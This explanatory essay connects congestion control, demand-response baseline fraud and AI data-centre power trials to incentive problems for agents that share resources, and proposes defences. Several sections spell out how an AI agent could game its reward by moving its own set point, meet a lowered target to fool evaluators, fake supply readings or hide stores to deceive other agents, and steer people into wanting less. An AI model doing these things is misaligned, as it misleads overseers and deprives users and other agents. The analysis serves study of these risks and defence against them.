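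On the internet, the usual signal of scarcity is a lost packet. When packets go missing, TCP, the protocol that carries most ordinary transfers, at least halves the amount of data it has in transit. Other traffic doesn't slow down in this way. Floyd and Fall (1999), in *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet*, simulated three TCP connections that shared a link with one sender that never slowed down. When the router forwarded packets in order of arrival, the unresponsive sender took more of the link the faster it sent, and at high rates it shut the others out. When the router gave all four equal weight, the unresponsive sender got about 25 per cent of the link. Equal weighting is in effect the uniform rule, which network engineers call max-min fairness.

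Equal shares did not prevent waste in another simulation, where three unresponsive senders pushed data through the shared link towards a second link that was far too narrow for it. Most of the data was dropped after crossing the first link. At high load, the network delivered 10 per cent of what it could have carried, and equal weights raised that only to 35 per cent. A cap stops an agent from taking more than its share, but the agent can still waste that share while others go short.

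Floyd and Fall therefore wanted routers to detect and restrict senders that don't back off. If the rate of packet loss quadruples, a TCP sender should roughly halve its rate, so one possible test fails any heavy sender that still sends at more than 90 per cent of its earlier rate. But they warned that a sender could beat this test by starting too high. Similarly, an agent that wants 8 units could take 16, halve its use when the shortage comes, and appear to have adapted well. Their other tests are based on the sending rate itself instead of the change in it, for example whether a sender uses more bandwidth than any standard TCP connection would in the same conditions.

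These simulations of a small network can't show how common such behaviour was. But the danger was real, because the internet had congestion collapses in the mid-1980s, largely because senders kept retransmitting packets that had never been lost.

### Lights on at an empty stadium

Electricity companies have encountered inflated baselines. In demand response programmes, a grid operator pays customers to use less power when supply is tight. Nobody can measure how much power a customer would otherwise have used, so the operator estimates it, and the customer can influence the estimate.

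On 24 September 2010, PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, declared an emergency that was due to start two hours later. The Maryland Stadium Authority then switched on the lights at the Camden Yards baseball park in Baltimore, although the Orioles were not playing there that day. *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), issued by FERC, the federal regulator of wholesale electricity markets, describes the case. Enerwise, the company that enrolled the stadium in PJM's programme, could calculate a cut in power use by subtracting the power used during an event from the power used in the two hours before it. Stadium staff testified that Enerwise had told them to "turn on everything" they could before events.

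If a site normally uses 6 megawatts and drops to 5, it has cut 1. If it first climbs to 8, dropping to 5 counts as a cut of 3. The increase also makes the shortage worse, because it comes just as the grid is running out of power.

Enerwise agreed to pay a penalty of $780,000, return $20,726 in profits and spend $500,000 on better metering and controls. It accepted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules. The profits came from 1.8 megawatts of backup power, not from the lights. PJM noticed the odd pattern, so nobody received payments for 2010 based on the inflated load. The stadium couldn't reliably provide the backup power, because its two generators tended to fail when they ran together. Enerwise had sent an engineer to keep both running during the official test in 2009, so the stadium passed, but it would probably have failed in an emergency.

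A New England case is a closer example of payment for an inflated baseline. The operator based each customer's baseline on its average use in each hour of the day. Rumford, a participant whose baseline was inflated, seemed to have cut its demand when it was only running its own generators as usual. FERC's staff recommended that the consultancy involved, Competitive Energy Services, pay a penalty of $7.5 million and return $166,841, and that its managing member, Dr Silkman, pay a further $1.25 million. Akin Gump's *FERC Orders Civil Penalties and Disgorgement for Manipulation* reports that FERC ordered penalties and repayment, and calls them severe for the sums gained.

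### AI data centres that cut their power on request

Machines that run AI have begun to take part in similar schemes. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2025 test of Emerald AI's software on 256 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, at a data centre in Phoenix. During two periods of peak demand, the cluster ran for three hours at 25 per cent below its average power. No job slowed by more than the limit the researchers had agreed for it.

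A larger set of tests followed in London, running for five days on 96 newer GPUs. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cluster met all of more than 200 power targets, including cuts of 10 to 40 per cent that lasted two to ten hours. In a surprise emergency, it shed about 30 per cent of its load within 40 seconds. Emerald AI's staff wrote much of both papers, and the grid events were mostly staged or replayed. CPower (2026), a company that sells demand response, claims cuts of up to 75 per cent in a press release about its own test. Still, the trials are good evidence that AI workloads can quickly cut their actual power use, which lowering a set point would not do by itself.

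These tests give no evidence about cheating, because no participant had a reason to cheat. But the Phoenix target was a percentage cut from average load, which rewards inflating that average beforehand. A cluster that ran pointless jobs to raise its average load by a third could then make the required 25 per cent cut just by returning to its normal load.

Agents could also exploit the job labels. In Phoenix, each job had a label from "Flex 0", which the software could not slow at all, to "Flex 3", which it could slow by up to half. The researchers chose the labels with their industry partners. In one of the four mixes of jobs, 14 of the 32 groups of GPUs ran Flex 0 work. If power fell in exact proportion to speed, slowing the other jobs as much as their labels allowed would cut total power by 25 per cent, just enough to meet the target. If the owner of the biggest training job had relabelled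 it Flex 0, the cut would have been only 12.5 per cent. The real margin is wider, because limiting a chip's power often reduces its speed by a smaller proportion. Colangelo and colleagues suggest rewarding users who accept flexible labels with lower prices or better access to computing. This should discourage refusal, but a large enough reward would tempt users to submit jobs they don't need and collect the benefit when the software pauses them.

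In a separate test, Williams and colleagues moved 10 per cent of a model's live traffic from Virginia to Illinois while Virginia's grid was under strain. This helps if Illinois has power to spare. But a meter in Virginia would record a saving even if total consumption hadn't changed, so agents that share a supply need meters that cover all of it.

In June, utilities and data centre companies were still looking for common operating guidelines for such schemes, according to *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026). Google, Nvidia and Emerald AI launched an alliance in September that wants to judge data centres on measures such as how fast, how long and how predictably they respond, according to *NVIDIA And Google Want AI Data Centers To Give Power Back* (Lilly, 2026). Floyd and Fall's warning applies to these measures too, though they are sensible for engineering,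 because a site that starts from too high a baseline can respond quickly, steadily and for hours without its operator giving up anything it wanted.

### Reward for wanting less

An agent can cheat by lowering its own set point, even without rivals, because the usual design rewards any fall in drive. Suppose its set point is 12 and its level is 9, so its drive, the squared deficit, is 9. Finding 3 more units of food would reduce the drive to zero and earn a reward of 9, but so would lowering the set point to 9. A good learner will lower the set point because that takes no effort, while finding food does.

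The designer can split the reward into the part that comes from eating and the part that comes from moving the set point. Suppose the agent eats 2 units, raising its level from 6 to 8, while its set point falls from 12 to 10. Its drive falls from 36 to 4, a drop of 32. Measured against the old set point, eating lowered the drive from 36 to 16, a drop of 20. The other 12 came from moving the set point, so the agent should receive a reward of only 20.

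Leaving out that part is necessary, but it creates a new loophole if the agent can influence when its set point moves. Consider this cycle:

| Step | Level | Set point | Drive | Change in drive counts? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 12 | 36 | – | – |
| Eats 2 units | 8 | 12 | 16 | yes | +20 |
| Set point falls | 8 | 8 | 0 | no | 0 |
| Uses 2 units at work | 6 | 8 | 4 | yes | −4 |
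| Set point rises | 6 | 12 | 36 | no | 0 |

The agent is back where it started but has earned 16. With a fixed set point, it would earn 20 and then lose 20 over the same cycle. So an agent that controls its own set point will learn to raise it before eating and lower it before working. Counting all the changes would close this loophole, because the total over the cycle would then be zero if the agent doesn't discount the future. But it would also bring back the reward for wanting less.

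Designers can prevent an agent from manipulating its set point for reward by tying the set point to a signal the agent can't affect and rewarding only what the agent does about its level. Khan's rule would not prevent this manipulation, because his animals' set points fall when they see less food. An agent that learned from reward under that rule could lower its set point by turning away from the food.

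The same trick can fool people who evaluate the agent. If an agent that normally answers ten requests an hour lowers its target to seven and answers seven, it has met its target, but three people are still waiting. Its owner should measure the share of received requests that it answered, whatever the target was. Credit can also become separated from results in the electricity market. In April 2026, FERC imposed a $722 million penalty on American Efficient. According to Mondaq's *What Regulators Can't See*, the company had collected roughly half a billion dollars over more than a decade for energy savings that, in the regulator's view, it had not caused.

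### Meters, reference values, audits and fines

Metering is the most useful remedy and often the cheapest, because electricity and computing time are easy to measure. It exposes refusal at once, and a supplier that can also enforce a cap doesn't need the agent's cooperation. The readings shouldn't come only from the agent. In London, the researchers checked the GPUs' own power readings against meters on the racks. But a meter measures only what an agent takes, not what it needs. In the stadium's case, metering accurately recorded the power used by the lights but couldn't show whether the stadium needed them on.

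Fixed reference values make it harder for agents to inflate their needs. If percentage cuts apply to an agent's average use over the past 30 days instead of its latest claim, the agent that wants 8 units a day has to use 12.8 a day for a month, or 144 units more than it wants. The inflated average gains it 2.4 units a day during a shortage, so the shortage has to last 60 days to make up for the extra use. This deters an agent that pays for what it uses, but not one that gets supplies free until the shortage starts. Old values also go out of date, and they favor whichever agents were most wasteful when the values were set. PJM once used fixed estimates of what households without detailed meters saved, then replaced them with data from a sample of meters because these were more accurate, according to a July order by FERC (2026).

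A ceiling is a better fixed value. An agent that promises to use no more than 8 units, rather than to cut its use by 4, gains nothing by using more beforehand. Some American customers already make such a promise, called a firm service level. In November 2025, FERC accepted stricter tests for them in the grid run by MISO, PJM's neighbour to the west, according to the Troutman Energy Report. A ceiling doesn't settle how much to pay for the promise, since that still depends on what the agent would have used. This problem disappears when agents are sharing a supply and nobody is paid to cut, which is one more reason to prefer a common cap to percentage cuts.

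Audits have to check what meters can't: whether agents report their floors honestly, whether their jobs are real, and whether each agent exists. The last check addresses a real problem. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalties* (2024) found that a company called Ketchup Caddy had registered customers for demand response without their knowledge or consent. Surprise tests are better than scheduled ones, as the stadium's generators showed.

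Fines deter only if they are large compared with the gain and the chance of getting caught. A cheat who has to return the profit and pay a fine on top expects to lose if the chance of detection is greater than

profit ÷ (profit + fine).

For Enerwise, which made a profit of $20,726 and was fined $780,000, that chance is about 2.6 per cent. For American Efficient it is about 41 per cent, even if the company had to return all the money, so the larger fine was the weaker deterrent.

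It is less clear who should be penalized when an AI agent cheats. Cutting the agent's share of the supply may push it below its floor, where punishment stops working in the models of desperate agents. It also hurts the agent's users for something they did not do. Fining the owner avoids both problems and penalizes the party who can change the design. Another risk is penalizing an agent that did not cheat. Floyd and Fall noted that a router could restrict an uncooperative sender to a normal share or give it less. Giving it less provides a real incentive to cooperate, but it also hurts wrongly accused senders. An agent with an unusually heavy workload looks much like one that refuses to adapt, so a sensible first penalty is to hold a suspected agent to the common cap and go below that only after an audit.

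## Could one agent lower another's set point for its own benefit?

An agent can get more of a scarce resource by lowering other agents' set points so that they demand less. Agents that adapt to scarcity lower their set points when a signal indicates that supply has fallen, so whoever controls the signal also controls how much they demand. A rival could fake the signal, cause a real shortage, threaten the other agents, or change their stored set points directly.

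### False alarms and hidden stores

Suppose the four agents have adapted to a supply of 28 units a day by lowering their set points to 1, 5, 9 and 13. The largest agent runs the meter that measures the supply, and one day it falsely reports 24. The other three lower their set points by another unit each and take 12 units between them. The largest takes the remaining 16, which is its full original set point. It would get the same amount by openly refusing to adapt, but this way the others see nothing wrong, because the reported supply explains why they have less.

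The agent can get the same result even if the meter is accurate. If it moves 4 units a day into a private store before the meter counts them, the meter shows 24. The others again take 12, and the largest agent takes 12 from the common supply and 4 from its store.

If the largest agent destroyed the 4 units instead, it would end up with 12, one fewer than before. Even that can leave it better off if the others' set points recover slowly. When the supply returns to 28, it can take 16 on every day that the others together still take only 12, so it more than makes up its loss on the first of those days.

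The uniform rule makes it pointless for an agent to lie about its own set point, but it doesn't prevent an agent from lowering the others' set points. With the original set points of 4, 8, 12 and 16, the rule gives the largest agent 8 units. If a false alarm first lowers the other three set points to 0, 4 and 8, the same rule gives it 16. Sprumont's proof covers what an agent claims for itself and takes the other agents' preferences as given.

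An attacker who can write to an agent's memory can lower the set point without sending a signal. A log of changes would show that someone had lowered it, unless the attacker can also edit the log. A change to the adjustment rule would be harder to notice. For example, raising the sensitivity factor in Khan's rule from 2 to 4 has no effect on the set point until the next time C changes.

### Eating less to avoid eviction

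Threats can make an animal eat less even when it has plenty of food. *Paragobiodon xanthosomus*, a small coral-dwelling goby, lives in groups ranked by size, in which only the largest fish breed. *The role of threats in animal cooperation* (Cant, 2010) describes experiments in which Wong and colleagues put these fish together in pairs. The larger fish tolerated a much smaller one but drove out one close to its own size, because a fish that close in size could often force the larger one to leave.

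In whole groups, subordinate fish stopped feeding as they neared the size at which a larger fish would evict them. *Stress, Subordination, and Anomalies of Feeding Across the Tree of Life* adds that when the researchers gave extra food to the fourth-ranked fish, about half soon stopped eating it, even though no larger fish interfered. These fish may have wanted less food, or they may have stayed hungry and held back out of fear.

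A size difference alone does not show that one fish intimidated the other. *Plasticity associated with adoption of social roles in clown anemonefish* reports that the dominant fish in a pair came to eat and grow more than the subordinate. But the subordinates grew about as much as fish that lived alone, so the difference may come from extra growth in the dominant fish.

Threats work best when the punishment is severe and restraint reliably prevents it. Dominant banded mongooses also evict subordinate females, but they often let them return, and they sometimes evict females that haven't bred. Subordinates therefore gain little by not breeding, and Cant reports no evidence that they hold back. An AI agent that could permanently cut others off from a shared charger would have a more effective threat, as the large gobies do.

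Successful intimidation is also hard to detect. *Resolving social conflict among females without overt aggression* points out that evictions are extremely rare in these fish because subordinates stop growing in time to avoid them. A log of attacks among AI agents could likewise be empty even if one agent intimidates all the others. To check for this, a designer could copy Wong and colleagues' test by offering the weaker agents extra units with and without the strongest agent present.

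Intimidation can also raise other agents' set points. An agent that bullies its neighbours may teach them to hoard, much as low-ranking starlings carry extra fat.

### An attack in Khan's equations

In Khan's simulation, an attack may lower the victim's set point directly. An attack raises the victim's C, the signal that imitates cortisol, by 0.3 times the intensity of the attack. Under the set-point rule, a rise in C lowers the energy set point by twice as much. For an attack of intensity 0.3,

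rise in C = 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

fall in set point = 2 × 0.09 = 0.18.

The victim's set point would drop from 0.7 to 0.52. An attack of intensity one third would push it to the floor of 0.5.

This is a deduction from the published equations. Khan does not report any such result, and his paper leaves it unclear whether attacks affect the set point at all. His set-point rule refers to an earlier equation for the rate of change of C, which includes only the animal's errors and the resources it can see. He describes the effect of attacks in the text below that equation. If his program includes attacks in the rate of change of C, the set point falls as calculated; otherwise, an attack raises C without changing the set point.

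Even if attacks lower the victim's set point, the attacker gains little. The set point falls by 0.18 units, which is less than one meal, and the victim still uses as much energy as before, or possibly more. In Khan and Cañamero's model, a rise of 0.09 in C makes an animal use an extra 0.00027 units a step, so after about 670 steps the victim would have used an extra 0.18 units, offsetting the drop in its set point.

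The victim's set point could also end up higher than before. After 700 steps at the higher level of C, it would have drifted back up to about 0.61. If C then fell by 0.09, the set point would rise by 0.18, to 0.79.

Khan's animals can't plan to exploit any of this, but an agent that learns from reward could. It would gain more if the set points were for daily intake, because it would benefit every day that its victim's set point stayed low.

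### A fetus and its mother's blood sugar

In pregnancy, a fetus can change how its mother's body regulates itself by releasing hormones into her blood. Haig (1993), in *Genetic conflicts in human pregnancy*, argues that their interests partly conflict. Natural selection favours fetal genes that draw more nutrients from the mother, and maternal genes that limit the transfer to what is best for her.

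Haig proposes that the placenta uses a hormone called placental lactogen to make the mother's body less responsive to insulin. Because insulin lowers blood sugar, her blood sugar would then stay high for longer after a meal, leaving more for the fetus. Her body counters this by making more insulin. If it can't make enough, she develops gestational diabetes.

On this account, the placenta lowers the mother's gain, not her set point. If each unit of insulin removes half as much sugar as before, she needs twice as much insulin to keep her blood sugar at the same level. An attacker therefore doesn't need to change a set point if it can weaken the response that defends it.

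The mother can't reduce the supply by constricting the arteries that feed the placenta, because cells from the fetus have remodeled them. She also can't make the blood that reaches the placenta less nutritious without depriving her own tissues. Haig similarly suggests that pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in the mother's blood pressure, may occur when a poorly nourished fetus increases its supply by raising the resistance of blood vessels in the rest of her body.

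The changes in insulin are well established, but the conflict is an interpretation. *Human Placental Lactogen in Relation to Maternal Metabolic Health and Fetal Outcomes* agrees that gestational diabetes reflects a failure to make enough extra insulin, but says researchers do not fully understand which hormones cause the changes. According to *Metabolic associations of human placental lactogen in pregnancies at high metabolic risk*, the placenta releases about a gram of placental lactogen a day near term, far more than the body makes of any other protein hormone. An escalating contest could explain such a large amount, but the amount doesn't prove a contest exists.

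*Placental Endocrine Activity* reports that the same hormone increases the number and output of the mother's insulin-producing cells, which helps her body counter it. This fits poorly with the idea of manipulation. Perhaps the mother's body has evolved to treat the hormone as a warning.

Mother and fetus also both benefit if the pregnancy succeeds, as *Nausea, vomiting and conflict in pregnancy* notes, which limits how far either should pursue its own interests against the other's. Two AI agents that belong to competing companies may have no such common interest.

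### When an AI system can change what people want

An AI system meant to meet people's needs could do so by getting them to want less. Suppose a system schedules home care for a woman who wants 12 hours of help a week, but it has only 9 to give. If it persuades her that 9 hours are enough, her 3-hour deficit disappears.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues study the general problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Most methods for training AI systems assume that people's preferences are fixed. In the paper's model, the system's actions can change a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions, which can change how the same event is scored. In one example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant has learned that people are more satisfied when it soothes their worries about health than when it keeps encouraging them, so it soothes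 hers. Alice ends up truly satisfied with her unhealthy diet.

Whether persuasion is worthwhile depends on which preferences count. Suppose the home-care system tries to keep the woman's total squared deficit small over ten weeks. Persuading her takes staff time, so she gets only 6 hours of help in the first week.

| Preferences that count | Total without persuasion | Total with persuasion | Does persuasion pay? |
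|---|---|---|---|
| What she wants each week | 90 | 36 | yes |
| What she wants at the end | 90 | 9 | yes |
| What she wanted at the start | 90 | 117 | no |

Carroll and colleagues argue that each of the three rows resembles some real systems. Recommender systems that learn to maximize clicks over time resemble the first, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. The usual way of training chatbots on human feedback is closer to the second, because people judge an answer after they have read it. A system that first learns what someone wants and then pursues it for a long time resembles the third.

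If each week is judged by what the woman wants that week, persuasion benefits the system only if it looks more than four weeks ahead, because persuasion raises her squared deficit to 36 in the first week and makes it 9 lower in each later week than it would otherwise be. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases in which a person can have either of two sets of preferences and can't go back after changing. If the person's average long-run score is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change. Shorter planning removes some of these incentives but not all, since clickbait, for example, is rewarded immediately and does its harm later.

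Using people's original wishes as the target removes the reward for persuasion in this example, but it has other problems. If years of poor service had already taught the woman to want only 9 hours, the system would treat 9 as her target even if she later wanted more. It can also hold people to wishes they no longer have. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one even after he came to hate it.

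The most cautious of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare lets a system act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. This rules out persuading the woman, but it can also rule out helping her. Suppose she would get 9 hours a week without the system. The system can't offer her a tenth hour, because that would be an improvement if she wants 12 hours but too many if she wants 9. They conclude that all eight objectives either permit undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical.

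Their examples are simple models, so they show that an incentive can exist, but not how often real systems act on it. There is some evidence that AI systems can influence people in this way. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites a study by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions without being told which tactics to use. It also cites evidence that people's beliefs changed in the short term during everyday advice conversations. But these systems had hidden aims from the start, so the findings don't show that a system would lower people's wants just to make its own job easier.

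Such a change might also be gradual and hard to see. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls this "preference laundering", in which a system appears to serve a user's wishes while slowly shaping them to suit its own objectives.

### Is someone who wants less well off?

Philosophers have long asked this question about people. Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of a fox that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. People, too, may stop wanting what they can't have, without noticing the reason. Amartya Sen warned that people who have been poor for a long time may learn to expect little and say they are content, so their satisfaction is a poor guide to how well they live. Martha Nussbaum made a similar argument about women who grew up with few options.

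Sen and Nussbaum would instead look at people's capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be, such as being well fed or free to move around. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) discusses capabilities as a possible aim for AI systems and reports that such measures have gained some agreement across cultures.

After the system has persuaded the woman, she has no deficit by her new set point and a deficit of 3 hours by her old one. Whether she is worse off depends on what the missing hours were for, which neither number measures. She has lost something important if they let her leave the house, however content she feels, but very little if they were spent on ironing she didn't care much about.

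Adaptation is often reasonable. A runner who loses a leg and takes up swimming is not deceiving herself, and she would probably be unhappier if she kept wanting to run. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many preferences that adjust to what is possible are fully rational, and that a person's own assessment of such preferences helps to distinguish the rational ones from the fox's sour grapes. Some wants are also harmful. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) notes that public health programmes already treat the desire to smoke as something they may legitimately try to change.

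*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) suggests a way to tell the difference. It contrasts a preference that an AI system has induced with an informed commitment that the person endorses on reflection and can revise. If the woman knows that carers are scarce and agrees to 9 hours so that a neighbour can have 3, her choice could easily meet this standard. Her choice doesn't meet it if the system told her that nobody in her condition needs more than 9.

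Endorsement is not enough by itself, because manipulation can produce it, as Alice's satisfaction with her diet shows. Kanwal and Tran also want people to endorse how their preferences have changed, but they judge this by people's final preferences. A system that had thoroughly changed those preferences would pass, so much of the protection has to come from a separate limit on the system's influence.

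The question is easier for an artificial agent with no interests of its own, because all that matters is whether it still does its work.

### Which defences work?

If the agents use the median of three supply readings, a dishonest agent has to corrupt two of them to mislead the others. For example, if the readings are 28, 28 and 24, the agents use 28. But this works only if the readings come from separate meters, and it doesn't help when an agent has actually removed 4 units from the supply. Detecting that also requires measuring how much each agent has stored.

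Set points should also depend only on a measure of the food supply. Khan's C responds to attacks as well as to food, so an attack might lower an agent's set point as a food shortage would. This rule would prevent that, but it would not stop intimidation, because a frightened agent can take less whatever its set point is.

Limiting how far and how fast a set point can fall reduces the damage from a false signal. Khan's floor prevents any attack from lowering the energy set point more than 0.2 below its usual value, but the whole drop can happen in one step. If the set point could fall by no more than 0.001 a step, the drop of 0.18 would take 180 steps, which would leave time to check the signal. In a real emergency, an agent could still pause some work at once and lower its set point only when other signals confirm the shortage.

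Kanwal and Tran propose similar limits for people. They compare someone's preferences with those the person would have had under a baseline, such as minimal intervention by the AI system. One limit caps the total gap over time. Another is meant to cap how fast the gap grows, but the formula as printed caps its size at any moment instead. With a limit of one hour, the home-care system could move the woman from 12 hours to 11 immediately. A limit on speed would compare this week's gap with last week's.

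The baseline is also a problem for people who have already adapted to hardship. If years of poor service had led the woman to want only 9 hours, the same limits would restrict a system that tried to help her expect more. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is not good enough where existing preferences reflect harms such as discrimination or addiction.

If cuts in a set point expire automatically, an agent that lies to get one has to keep lying to maintain it. If each cut expires after a day unless a new report supports it, and auditors check one report in ten at random, the chance of lying for 30 days without getting caught is about 4 per cent. Quick expiry also removes most of the benefit of destroying supplies for a day. People's lowered wants don't expire, but a care service can regularly offer the original 12 hours again, much as Wong and colleagues offered food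 to the gobies. If the woman declines, her refusal is only weak evidence that she doesn't need the hours, because people can get used to going without.

The most promising defence is to make sure that nobody gains when others want less. In the false-alarm example, the meter shows 24 units when there are 28. If the supplier limits the agents to shares of the reported supply, they get 0, 4, 8 and 12, and 4 units are left over. If the supplier keeps these in reserve, the agent that lied gets one unit fewer than if it had told the truth, and the surplus reveals the false report. For the same reason, the home-care system should get no credit when its clients' wants fall, and someone else should check what the clients can still do.

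In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Pihlakas requires that agents neither resist nor induce changes to set points, which would make the agents themselves part of the defence. If every agent followed both rules, none would manipulate another. But an agent that never resists can't protect itself from one that breaks the rules. According to Haig, a mother stays healthy because her body does resist. An agent should therefore accept changes only from people or systems with authority over it, and report any other attempts to change its set points. Whoever has that authority could still lower every set point in the group, which is a good reason to audit higher-ups, as Pihlakas also wants.

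Inducing a change is also hard to define. Carroll and colleagues count any departure from what would have happened if the AI system had done nothing. By that standard, an agent influences the others' set points just by eating its share, since this leaves less food for them to see. A workable rule would compare the agent with one that takes its agreed share and reports the supply honestly. Pihlakas acknowledges that the details of his requirement still need to be worked out and tested.
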